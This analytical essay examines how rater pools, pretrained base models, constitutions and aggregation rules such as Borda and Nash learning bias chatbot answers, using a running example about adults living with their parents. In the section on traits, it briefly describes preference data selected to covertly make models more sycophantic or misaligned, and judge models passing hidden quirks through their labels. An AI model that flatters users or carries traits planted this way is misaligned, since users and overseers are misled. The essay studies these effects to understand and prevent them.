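
Differences by ethnicity were statistically significant for all nine models, those by religion and location for eight, and those by education for only two. The largest gap between groups tends to be bigger when there are many groups and some are small, which probably exaggerates the figures for religion. PRISM participants also chose their own topics, so a reward model's scores may match the judgements from one region less closely because people there asked harder or more contentious questions.

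Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps by location arise because developers hire raters mainly in a few countries, and that the gaps by education are smaller because raters' education levels vary fairly evenly. But the second suggestion conflicts with the published rater pools, where graduates were heavily over-represented. If that imbalance had so little effect on the scores, an imbalance of nationality may not explain the gaps by location either.

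One comparison by Li and colleagues suggests that the preference data matters. Two of the reward models, RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B, were built from the same pretrained model but trained on different preference datasets. The gap by location was 8.1 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 5.1 for Eurus-RM-7B, and the gap by religion was 14.9 and 9.9 points respectively. The datasets probably contributed to the difference, but their topics or candidate responses could be responsible as easily as their raters.

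### What pretraining contributes

A reward model is usually built from a language model that has already been trained on a large amount of text. The developer replaces the language model's last layer with one that outputs a score, then trains the model on the preference data. The reward model may therefore have leanings before it learns from any rater.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such leanings in ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Earlier work found that a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer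 trained both on the same preference data.

The same pattern appeared across 54 versions of the question. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", relatively higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", relatively higher. When the models were asked for the worst thing ever, this difference reversed. The differences were of medium size (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations), and Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of the underlying models, including versions that had only been pretrained.

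They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed only during the first third of training. About 100,000 comparisons from a larger dataset removed most of it, but reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model, still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's pair of reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

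A developer with as much human data as Meta collected for Llama 2 may therefore overcome this inheritance. However, Christian and colleagues trained only small models, and the gap between the Llama and Gemma families was generally wider in larger ones. They also tested one-word answers, which are very different from a paragraph of advice.

The two responses about living with one's parents at thirty nevertheless differ over something close to "Freedom" and "Love". B ends with a plan for independence, while A lists looking after relatives among the reasons to stay. The same raters might produce a slightly different default on this question depending on which company's model the developer started from.

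Pretraining also affects the result in a second way, because the language model that the reward model trains already favours some answers. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer A, but that before this stage the model produces B 70% of the time. An accurate reward model scores A ln 4 above B. With β equal to 1, the odds of A become (0.3 × 4) to 0.7, so the trained model produces A about 63% of the time. If the reward model has instead inherited a lean towards independence and scores A only ln 2 above B, the odds become (0.3 × 2) to 0.7, and the trained model still produces B about 54% of the time, even though 80% of raters preferred A.

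This makes it risky to infer the raters' position from the trained model. In this example, a critic who saw response B 54% of the time would naturally but wrongly suspect the raters.

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, also suspect pretraining. They had four small Llama and Qwen models label posts and comments for hate speech, violence, offensiveness or unacceptability, and picked out the cases where a model's label matched no human rater's. They used these cases to build a profile of each model and compared it with the profiles of human raters around the world. If all groups were equally close to a model, 25% of each group would be among the closest quarter of raters. The figure was usually about 22% for men aged 18 to 30 in Sub-Saharan Africa and about 29% for women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania.

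Lai and colleagues reason that models from two different companies would not share this pattern unless it came from similar pretraining text. That is possible, but all four models had also learned to follow instructions, so the comparison does not isolate pretraining. Each profile also consists of only three numbers, which leaves little room for models to look different. And when the researchers built the models' profiles from the same dataset as the human raters' profiles, the closest and furthest groups of raters varied from model to model. The study's evidence that models are imperfect substitutes for some groups of raters is stronger than its evidence about the cause.

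### Traits in choices about something else

The judgements discussed so far are about the quality being rated. More strangely, raters' choices between quite neutral responses might carry traces of their other opinions, which the model could then pick up.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that makes this less far-fetched. It builds on work by Aden-Ali and colleagues, who start from ordinary preference data and an instruction describing a trait, such as flattering the user. For each pair of responses, they measure how much the instruction increases a model's preference for the response that the rater chose, and they keep the pairs with the largest increase. Training on these pairs made several models more sycophantic or, with another instruction, more misaligned, compared with training on a random selection from the same data.

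The individual choices were made for other reasons, so a pattern of choices can evidently pass on a trait that isn't plain in any one of them. But the researchers picked the pairs to produce the effect. A real group of raters would favour the relevant pairs only slightly, and any influence on unrelated opinions would probably be much weaker. Ali and colleagues' results also suggest limits, since training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's did not detectably change emotional awareness, and training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness did not detectably change toxicity.

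The worry is more pressing when one model does all the judging, because its quirks do not average out as those of many raters might. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) describes a way to test whether such quirks reach the trained model. The experimenter instructs a judge model to favour a particular animal, then has it choose between sequences of numbers written by a neutral model. The experimenter then trains the neutral model on those choices, asks for its favourite animal, and compares the answer with that of a model trained on a neutral judge's choices. The numbers contain nothing about animals, so any difference must have come through the judge's choices.

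### When a model does the judging

AI feedback replaces the rater with a model like this. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. The developer writes a set of principles. A model drafts a response, criticizes the draft using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten versions. In the next stage, a judge model reads pairs of responses and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. Its choices become preference data, and training continues as it would with human choices.

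Ali and colleagues object that AI feedback methods bypass human disagreement by fixing the norms in advance, and so may enforce a narrow set of values. This risk is real, but human feedback carries it too. OpenAI's researchers also wrote instructions for InstructGPT's raters in advance, and a majority vote removes disagreement just as effectively.

A constitution mainly changes whose position matters. The people who write the principles matter more, because the judge model fills the gaps in them rather than a rater drawing on their own upbringing. If the principle is to prefer the response that better respects the user's way of life, the judge must still decide whether B's reassurance that there is "nothing to be ashamed of" is kind or condescending. It will do so using whatever it learned about families from its pretraining text and from any human raters who helped to train it. Raters whom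 the developer no longer employs may therefore still have some influence.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. It replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some cases with especially high stakes. No list of rules could anticipate every question about living with family, so explanations have an advantage, but they also leave more to interpretation. For example, an explanation of why people's independence matters doesn't settle whether a man who lives with his mother lacks it, whereas a rule to mention the cost of housing would leave a model little choice.

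A published constitution is harder to mistake for a neutral standard than a reward model is, because it names the company responsible and outsiders can read it and object. Delgado's questions about a small circle of scholars apply to the people who wrote it, who work for one company and decide whose criticism to act on. But someone who asks a chatbot about living at home sees only the answer, not which principle shaped it or how that principle was interpreted.

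Developers could measure how much the judge model's reading of the constitution matters by keeping the text fixed, replacing a judge built on Gemma with one built on Llama, and counting how many verdicts on family life change. Then they could keep the judge, rewrite the relevant passage, and count again. If changing the judge alters more verdicts than changing the text, the position that reaches the user comes less from the people who wrote the constitution than from those who wrote the judge's pretraining data, most of whom did not know their writing would teach a model what is normal.

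## What diversifying the raters changes and what it leaves alone

Critics of dominant scholarship want a wider range of people to produce it. A developer can do the equivalent by hiring a wider range of raters, but what users notice depends on how training uses those raters' choices. The effect is easy to calculate for a single question.

### Adding a minority to the pool

Suppose that all of a developer's raters come from a group that picks response A, which treats living with one's parents at thirty as ordinary, 90% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula puts A's score above B's by ln 9, or 2.20. The developer then recruits from a second group, whose members pick A only 10% of the time, until they make up 13% of the pool. A's share of all the choices is now

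0.87 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.10 = 0.796

and the gap in scores is ln(0.796/0.204), or 1.36. Thirteen per cent of the raters have removed 38% of the gap. If half of the raters came from each group, the gap would be zero.

How much of this reaches users depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the earlier model. If the model was equally likely to produce A and B before this stage, training makes the odds of A over B exp(gap/β) to 1.

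| Raters | Score gap | Odds of A, β = 1 | Odds of A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group only | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 |
| 13% from the second group | 1.36 | 3.9 to 1 | about 800,000 to 1 |
| Half from each group | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

When β is 1, adding the second group of raters doubles B's share of the answers, from 10% to 20%. When β is 0.1, B almost never appears, with or without the second group. That group would have to make up 43% of the raters for B to reach even 10% of the answers. At this lower β, an auditor comparing the two reward models would find a clear change that a user would not notice in the answers.

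The developer could raise β, but β normally has the same value for every question. If 20% of raters pick the wrong dose of a medicine, a model trained with β at 1 could give the wrong dose 20% of the time. A low β helps when the minority is mistaken but does harm when the minority just has different preferences, and the formula treats both cases the same way.

When a balanced pool of raters splits evenly on a question, the gap between the two sides is zero and their ratings don't shift the model's answer, so the answer still depends on the pretraining text.

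### What a pooled score measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call a rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the rater's choices but isn't given to the reward model. They prove that pooling such choices amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. Given unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a flexible enough reward model, the scores rank responses by their average chance of being chosen over the alternatives.

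This rule counts how many raters prefer a response but not how much it matters to them. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot on its customers' feedback to help school students apply to American colleges. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose this saves 80% of students a little reading, worth one point each, and deprives the other 20% of advice worth 20 points each. Students are then 3.2 points worse off on average, although 80% of the choices favoured the change. A representative pool of raters would not prevent this if low-income students were a fifth of the population.

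The Borda count can also pass over a response that beats every other one head to head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. Suppose we add a response C, which bluntly tells the user to move out by next month, and 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A. A beats each rival with 60% of the votes. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score. Adding C moves B ahead of A even though no rater has changed their preference between the two.

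Siththaranjan and colleagues add that such a rule gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% had pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would have fallen to 40% and A would have won. Paid raters seldom know enough about the other raters and candidates to try this, though an organised campaign in a public consultation might.

Elections have a fixed list of candidates, but a chatbot can give endless different responses and produces new ones as it learns. Results from voting theory are therefore a better guide to what can go wrong in training than to how often it does.

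Even the average user may do badly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this with "distortion", the worst-case ratio between the highest average satisfaction any permitted model could give and the average the trained model gives. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that people get half of what they could have had.

The result depends on how sharply people's choices follow their preferences. (Gölz and colleagues also write this sharpness as β, but it is unrelated to the penalty.) At a sharpness of 5, someone who gets full value from one response and none from another picks the better one 99% of the time. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 at that sharpness, or below 1.08 at a sharpness of 1.

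More decisive raters make the guarantee worse because hesitation carries information about how strongly people prefer an option. People who barely prefer A split almost evenly, while people who care a great deal nearly always choose it. If everybody always picks their favourite, the choices don't show how much anyone cares.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat on average in direct comparisons. When choices are sharp, ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization have at least about twice the distortion, and adding the penalty can make them far worse. These are constructed worst cases, so they don't predict how any particular chatbot will behave.

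However, Nash learning would not bring response B back. A wins 79.6% of the comparisons, so the mixture of responses that no other mixture beats is all A, as far as the penalty allows. Even the method with the best guarantee for the average user can produce results that don't reflect the minority's preferences.

### Counting the minority differently

The cheapest alternative is to weight each group's choices. To make the two groups count equally, the developer would multiply each choice from the second group by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7. In a pool of 100 raters, the personal habits of the 13 in the second group would each count almost seven times, and the result would be about as precise as one from 45 equally weighted raters. Giving the two groups equal weight also brings the gap back to zero, with the consequence described above.

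A developer can instead send a question to raters from the group it affects. This draws on relevant experience, but somebody has to decide who is affected. A question about living at home might affect the thirty-year-old, his parents, or a sister who moved out and still pays part of their rent. Táíwò's objection to deference applies here too, because the people who reach a rating platform may not be typical of their group.

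*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) gives the designer finer control. The researchers trained a network to predict whether each rater in a dataset would label a new comment toxic. The person running the system then describes a jury, such as six men and six women drawn equally from four racial groups. The software assembles 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages.

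Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries and analysed the choices of 16 of them. The share of non-white people in the juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. The juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on about 14% of comments, mostly ones on which the original raters had disagreed more than usual.

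That figure may overstate the effect of choosing different people. The standard classifier was a separate model and was worse than the jury system even at predicting the dataset's own average ratings, so the two would sometimes have disagreed even if the jury had matched the dataset's mix of raters. Running the jury system with that original mix would separate the effect of changing the raters from the effect of changing the model.

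Gordon and colleagues acknowledge the method's drawbacks. One person chooses the jury and could fill it with racists. The system needs private facts about raters, such as their sexual orientation, which might leak. A platform could blame an unpopular decision on its jury. Predicting each rater's judgment avoids treating a group as if all its members agreed, but combining the predictions into a single verdict still hides their disagreement.

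Other methods keep the groups' ratings separate for longer. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model must misrepresent groups with different preferences, and that the error is larger for smaller and more distinctive groups. In the example above, the pooled figure of 79.6% is 10 points from the first group's true figure and 70 points from the second's.

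One experiment tested how the relative size of two rater groups affects a single reward model. GPT-4 played both groups, with different instructions for each. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, which is worse than chance.

Their alternative starts with two reward models. The software assigns each rater to the model that better predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats. Raters don't have to report their demographics. In a test with simulated raters, the software sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. The developer then trains one language model, at each step improving it for whichever group it currently serves worst.

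The results for one pair of groups show how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the trained model's answers over the original model's.

| Training | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups 10 to 1 | 55% | 45% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56% | 52% |
| Two reward models, worst-served group first | 57.5% | 60% |

Balancing the pool accounted for almost half of the improvement for the smaller group, and changing the method accounted for the rest. But the evaluation used only 50 prompts, and simulated raters who follow one instruction are much easier to sort than real people, who may score the same reply differently on different days.

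It is also suspicious that nobody lost anything. In a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, one group wanted film reviews to be positive and the other wanted them short, and a review can easily be both. A and B are harder to combine. A model that served both groups equally well would give each response half the time, and the share of people who got the response they preferred would fall from 79.6% to 50%. The majority would reasonably ask why a group one-seventh its size should have that much influence.

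One way to avoid this conflict is to give different people different answers. If the first group gets A and the second gets B, 90% of people get the response they would have picked. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that does this for many overlapping groups, so a user can count as Brazilian, young and religious at once. The method guarantees each group a result close to the best that any method could promise it.

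In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This means the best single mixture of coffees for that group would have pleased it 8% more than what it got, compared with 28% more under Nash learning.

To use this method, the developer has to name the groups in advance and know which groups each person belongs to, both during training and whenever that person uses the product. Smaller groups require more comparisons overall. The method also works against some individuals, since one in ten people in the second group would have preferred A but will get B because of their group.

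Personalized reward models go further by using information about each person. Liu and colleagues review several and argue that the central difficulty is deciding whether to estimate an average, a figure for each group, a figure for each person, or something everyone can tolerate. Collecting more data will not settle which of these to estimate.

### Responses nobody offers

All of these methods start from choices that raters have already made among candidate responses. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, mostly researchers at Meta, investigated how much choice raters have. Their study produced Community Alignment, the dataset in which raters disagreed so strongly about bulleted lists.

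They used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and custom, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first.

The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For each, they prepared three responses: a balanced one and two that leaned towards opposite ends of a scale. The two scales accounted for 70% of the prompts. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. Every participant saw 20 prompts in a local language and chose among the three prepared responses and an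 ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

People's choices varied widely within every country. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales. In English, almost all of the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of the human scores.

The 41% figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two scales. It is not the share of people whom the models satisfied. Each person's score is based on few choices, perhaps seven per scale, so some of the variation is probably noise. Someone who clicked at random would tend to score in the middle and be counted as a person the models failed to match. People also chose from a menu that included both extremes, while the models wrote freely.

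The finding about candidate responses does not depend on who the raters are. Developers usually get candidates by asking a model the same question several times. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four this way, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response, and 30% contained one that reflected survival values. Making the models' choice of words more random did not reliably help.

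They then asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose to 53%. Recruiting more varied raters could not have had this effect, because raters can choose only from the responses they are shown.

The difference also affects training. Zhang and colleagues tried four ways of steering a model towards each end of the scales using conversations from PRISM, whose raters Kirk and colleagues had recruited for their variety. All four worked poorly with PRISM's original responses, even though these came from 21 models, but much better with responses that a single model had generated to differ from one another. The researchers then used this way of generating responses to collect 233,319 comparisons in the five countries.

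Response A, which mentions saving money and looking after relatives, probably lies nearer the traditional and survival ends of the scales than Response B. If so, a developer who just samples four answers about living at home may often get four versions of B. The remedy takes little effort, but it shifts some of the power to the model's interpretation of "diverse values". Even with the remedy, 40% of the sets contained no traditional response.

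### Simulated raters

Recruiting real people is slow, so a developer might ask a model to answer as if it belonged to a given group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* by having 23 open models rate how intimate, offensive or polite texts were. They compared the spread of each model's ratings with the spread among real people of a given gender, age, race or education.

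When the prompt included no profile, the models' ratings most closely matched those of white and college-educated raters. In models that had only been pretrained, the gap between how well they matched white raters and Black raters was equivalent to moving more than a third of the ratings by one step on a five-point scale. The gap was about half as large in models also trained to follow instructions. Replacing raters with a model given no profile therefore does not remove the raters' social position from the process.

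Adding a profile made results worse for the people it was supposed to represent. It moved the instruction-trained models closer to majority groups and further from minority ones, especially when they judged offensiveness. Profiles that combined two characteristics made this worse. Pretrained models did not show this pattern, so instruction training may be a cause.

One comment in the data criticised laws about women's bodies and contained a swear word. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale, and one found it very offensive. When the prompt described the rater as a woman, Llama gave 84% of its probability to "not offensive at all". Four women are too few to establish what women think, but the example shows that prompting a model with a rater's profile can make a divided group look nearly unanimous.

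Each text had about six ratings in all, so the real groups were small for most texts. The researchers checked that differences in group size did not explain their results. Simulated raters may still help predict whether people will disagree about a response, but they are a poor way to find out what a particular group thinks, and they are worst for the groups that are hardest to recruit.

### Public input into written principles

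Developers can also let the public help write the principles that raters or judge models apply. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not balance it by race. The researchers also excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI.

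Participants voted on one another's suggestions and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that training on principles could not meet, which left 275 statements. Software then sorted the participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.

Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the share of the first group that agreed with it by the share of the second. A statement with 90% support in one group and 10% in the other scores 0.09, regardless of the groups' sizes. They added statements to the new constitution, starting with the highest-scoring, until it had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's existing one. The lowest score included was 0.723, which a statement would get with about 85% support in each group.

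*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that this process is still a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, because multiplying the shares lets the smaller group block a principle the larger group wants. It does not let the smaller group add a principle of its own.

The awkward result is that the public influences the constitution mainly on subjects where it already agrees. If the two groups of raters in the earlier example voted on "Treat living with one's parents as ordinary", the principle would score 0.09, and so would its opposite. Neither would enter the constitution, and the judge model would decide such cases from what it had learned elsewhere.

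Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less social bias on a standard test covering nine characteristics, and did equally well in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the question in positive terms where the other model refused. The researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles. They also acknowledge making many decisions themselves, including the example statements, the wording and the cut-off.

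OpenAI tried something similar with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, ranked four responses to each of between five and 20 prompts. Three of the responses to each prompt reflected different realistic opinions, so the participants had a better range of views to choose from than most raters do.

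A model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned politics, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Interpreting the 80% also requires knowing how often participants agreed with one another. The ranking model had itself been trained on human preference data, and OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably affected how the model interpreted the Model Spec.

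OpenAI chose the prompts, turned the rankings into proposed changes, and after internal review accepted some, postponed some and rejected others. It had reasonable grounds for caution, because participants had judged each behaviour separately, for example without weighing erotica against children's safety, and could not see risks such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. In Coyne's terms, both exercises gathered evidence for the designers without giving the public authority over them.

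### Preferences to refuse and facts to get right

Some minority preferences should be rejected, so a developer who tries to preserve minority views needs a way to refuse those ones. For example, if a group of raters enjoys jokes at immigrants' expense, a method that always favours the worst-served group will prioritise that group's preferences for as long as it is the worst served.

Ordinary pooling is a bad way to filter out objectionable preferences, because it discards whichever preferences are rare. It removes advice about the Pell Grant as readily as demeaning jokes, and it keeps the jokes if most raters like them. A written rule against demeaning people would at least exclude the jokes for the right reason.

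It also helps to ask whose life a preference concerns. A plan for moving out concerns the life of the person who asks for it, while mocking immigrants harms other people. This distinction does not settle every case, since advice on disciplining children affects both the parent who asks and the child. As with Hicks's moral rule for scholarly communities, a rule based on this distinction is safest when narrow.

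Another objection is that a model that accommodates many views will become less accurate. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, consider a version in which varied knowledge corrects mistakes but varied moral values threaten objectivity. Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, they reply that varied moral values threaten objectivity only if it means the absence of moral values. Other kinds of objectivity matter because they give people grounds for trust.

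That is a good reply for questions such as whether a remark is condescending, but it doesn't justify letting raters' values influence the dose of a medicine. González Barman and colleagues also suggest that balanced answers can emerge from raters who each take a clear side. The pooling calculation shows that this isn't guaranteed, because with a low β a pool containing both sides can still produce a model whose answers favor only one.

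Limited evidence suggests that developers can treat the two kinds of question differently. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, used a model to simulate ten votes on each pair of responses in a reward model's training data. They then trained the reward model to score the two responses further apart when the votes agreed than when they were split. To test it, they asked three people to estimate how ten others would split on each of 150 pairs.

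The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the 106 pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers, and stayed at 0.80 for the 44 whose prompts had one correct answer. The improvement is small enough to be chance, but there was no sign of a loss on factual questions. The public constitution's equal score in mathematics also suggests no such loss.

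Information about disagreement may even improve safety. Anthropic's 2022 data combined raters' choices for helpfulness with their choices for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on this data to estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number, then marked responses down when the range was wide. This made the reward model much less likely to prefer harmful responses that users had obtained by tricking a chatbot, because those responses tended to score well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness.

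In that experiment, the disagreement came from two sets of instructions, not two social groups. Applying the same caution to answers about living with one's parents would lower the scores of both A and B, since each displeases somebody, and favour a bland answer that nobody minds. That answer would not much help a user who wanted to know whether his life was normal.

### Matching remedies to faults

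Varied raters would correct some of the faults that can distort a model's sense of what is normal, but others need a different remedy.

| Fault | Would more varied raters fix it? | More direct remedy | Cost of that remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the pool knows the way of life in question | Yes, if the developer recruits for that knowledge | Ask about experience, not just demographics | The right people may not use rating platforms |
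| The pool does not match the population it stands for | Yes | Representative samples or group weights | A few people's habits may count several times over |
| The majority's answer crowds out the rest | Only when the pool is close to evenly split | Different answers for different users | Users must reveal personal information |
| A few people have much more at stake | Rarely | Separate reward models, with priority for the worst-served group | Many users may get an answer they like less |
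| The candidate responses are all alike | No | Candidates that deliberately differ in values | Somebody must decide which differences matter |
| The written rules settle the answer | No | Published rules and public input | Contested subjects may drop out of the rules |
| Checks treat dissent as error | No, and the checks may discard the new raters' views | No agreement tests on matters of opinion | Careless work becomes harder to spot |
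| The starting model already leans one way | Only if the new pool clearly leans the other way | A different starting model or different pretraining text | Retraining is expensive |
| The designers can ignore the result | No | A promise to be bound by it | They may have to accept answers they think are wrong |
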